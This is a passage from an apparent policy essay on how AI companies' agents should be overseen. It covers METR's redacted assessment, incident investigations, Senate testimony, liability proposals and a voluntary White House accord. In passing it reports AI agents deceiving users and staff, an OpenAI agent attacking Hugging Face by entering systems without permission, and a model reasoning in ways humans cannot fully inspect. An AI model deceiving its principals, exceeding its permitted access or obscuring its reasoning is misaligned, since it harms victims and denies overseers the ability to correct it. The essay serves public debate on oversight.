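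Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument for redacting details of how a company makes faster progress. It would justify far fewer redactions in a study of misconduct, because a competitor would not learn how to train a better model from an account of how an agent deceived its user.

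Despite the redactions, METR contradicted Anthropic, writing that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. thezvi reads METR as implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence, and backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If a second group of experts could read the full version in confidence, they could check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the details.

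### Incident logs and investigations

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies systematically log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

The investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fix would address the cause. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They could learn more by removing parts of the training data to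 see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a shorter one could establish the basic facts first.

Logs would fill two gaps in the May evidence. Many of the public descriptions were too short to grade with confidence, and the catalogue contains little about why particular agents misbehaved. Logs would also preserve incidents that a company noticed but did not publish. However, evaluators would still need to know how many tasks the agents had attempted to calculate a rate, and the logs would omit misconduct that nobody noticed.

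METR's researchers would also still need the company's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. An investigation would start only after a clearly defined trigger and cover only the incident that set it off. Such a body could have looked at the full two months of OpenAI's incident. It would not replace a study like METR's, which assesses companies before anything has gone badly wrong.

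### More public reporting

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

METR's president, Chris Painter, opened his Senate testimony by arguing that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about what the best models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents misbehave. Painter also warned that agents now do so much so quickly that people often cannot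 supervise them in detail. Senator Andy Kim added that many incidents may never become public.

Most of the public incidents in the May catalogue came from Anthropic's documents because companies publish unevenly. More reporting would correct that imbalance, but if reporting stays voluntary, the most candid company will continue to look the worst. Representative Suhas Subramanyam therefore wants to make it mandatory, according to The Indian Express. Even then, a company can report only what it detects, and its account may be too favourable, as METR found with Anthropic's August report. Public reporting works better if an outsider can compare it with the company's records.

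### Compulsory assessment of internal use

Secure AI Now calls on Congress to require the kind of assessment that METR had to ask companies to accept. Evaluators would regularly assess each company as a whole, with access to its internal models and to private information about how it uses and protects them. The report would not need the company's approval, and it would show where the company had made redactions. When the May study came out, nearly all AI bills in Congress concerned testing before public release, not internal use. Secure AI Now compares the proposal to nuclear power, for which the United States created an independent regulator without waiting for a meltdown.

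This proposal would change the terms of the May study the most, because a company could neither decline to take part nor withdraw quietly. The law would need to specify how much a company may redact. It also could not easily compel helpfulness, since a reluctant company could answer every question literally and volunteer nothing. By contrast, two Anthropic specialists worked closely with METR on its assessment of the company's progress, meeting METR's researchers frequently and spending a lot of time collecting data.

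There may also be too few people to do the work. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said the organization had struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard. A scheme that covered every large developer several times a year might have to rely on less experienced assessors, who would be easier for a company to satisfy.

Lawmakers have proposed something similar, though possibly narrower. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a House bill from July that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Depending on its scope, such an audit might check whether a model is well protected against theft but not whether the company's own agents are misbehaving.

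Access of any kind, including a right to see transcripts, helps little if investigators cannot understand what they are reading. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, said that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in a way that people could not fully understand. He said that training another model to translate would be "a very brittle solution". According to Liu, Hobbhahn recommended preserving people's ability to inspect models' reasoning. METR's judgement in May depended on that ability.

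### Liability

Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, on the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". A company that had to pay for the damage its agents caused would have a financial reason to monitor them properly, whether or not an evaluator was due to visit.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University who also testified, said that existing negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws may offer some ways to hold companies accountable. He told the news site Tech Policy Press that a clearer law would be better than many confusing court cases. Criminal laws often require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to an autonomous system. Ohm suggested strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning that a victim would not have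 to prove the company was careless.

Liability would address the weak incentives behind some of the gaps in the May evidence, and lawsuits could force companies to hand over records. But most of the incidents in METR's catalogue had no obvious outside victim who could sue. An agent that deceives its own company's staff may cause no measurable loss, even if the deception reveals a dangerous tendency. Liability could also discourage companies from recording or publishing incidents, since full records might be used as evidence against them. A law could reduce this problem by requiring logs and penalising companies that failed to keep them.

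Some lawsuits do not depend on damages. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The group asked the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### Voluntary commitments

Also on 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them too. All of them should report to an independent committee of the company's board. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding"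 and said AI companies should police themselves.

Supporters of this approach worry mainly about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China", as The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports. Senator Joni Ernst argued at the hearing that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely. The race is a better argument against pausing development than against inspecting it, because METR's May study did not require the companies to stop work.

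The accord would extend outside checks to xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, neither of which took part in the May study. It also covers training and internal controls, which tests of finished models miss. But a company could still withdraw, and Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could stop being "morally bound". Auditors would also report to the company's board, so the public would see their findings only if the company published them.

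Companies have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, but the first one appointed has business ties to the company it will assess. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, other evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so Anthropic's arrangement is weaker in this respect than METR's in May. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

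Not all of the industry prefers voluntary rules. According to Semafor, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted to work with Congress on national safety regulation. That leaves open whether OpenAI would accept an evaluator whose scope it could not limit.
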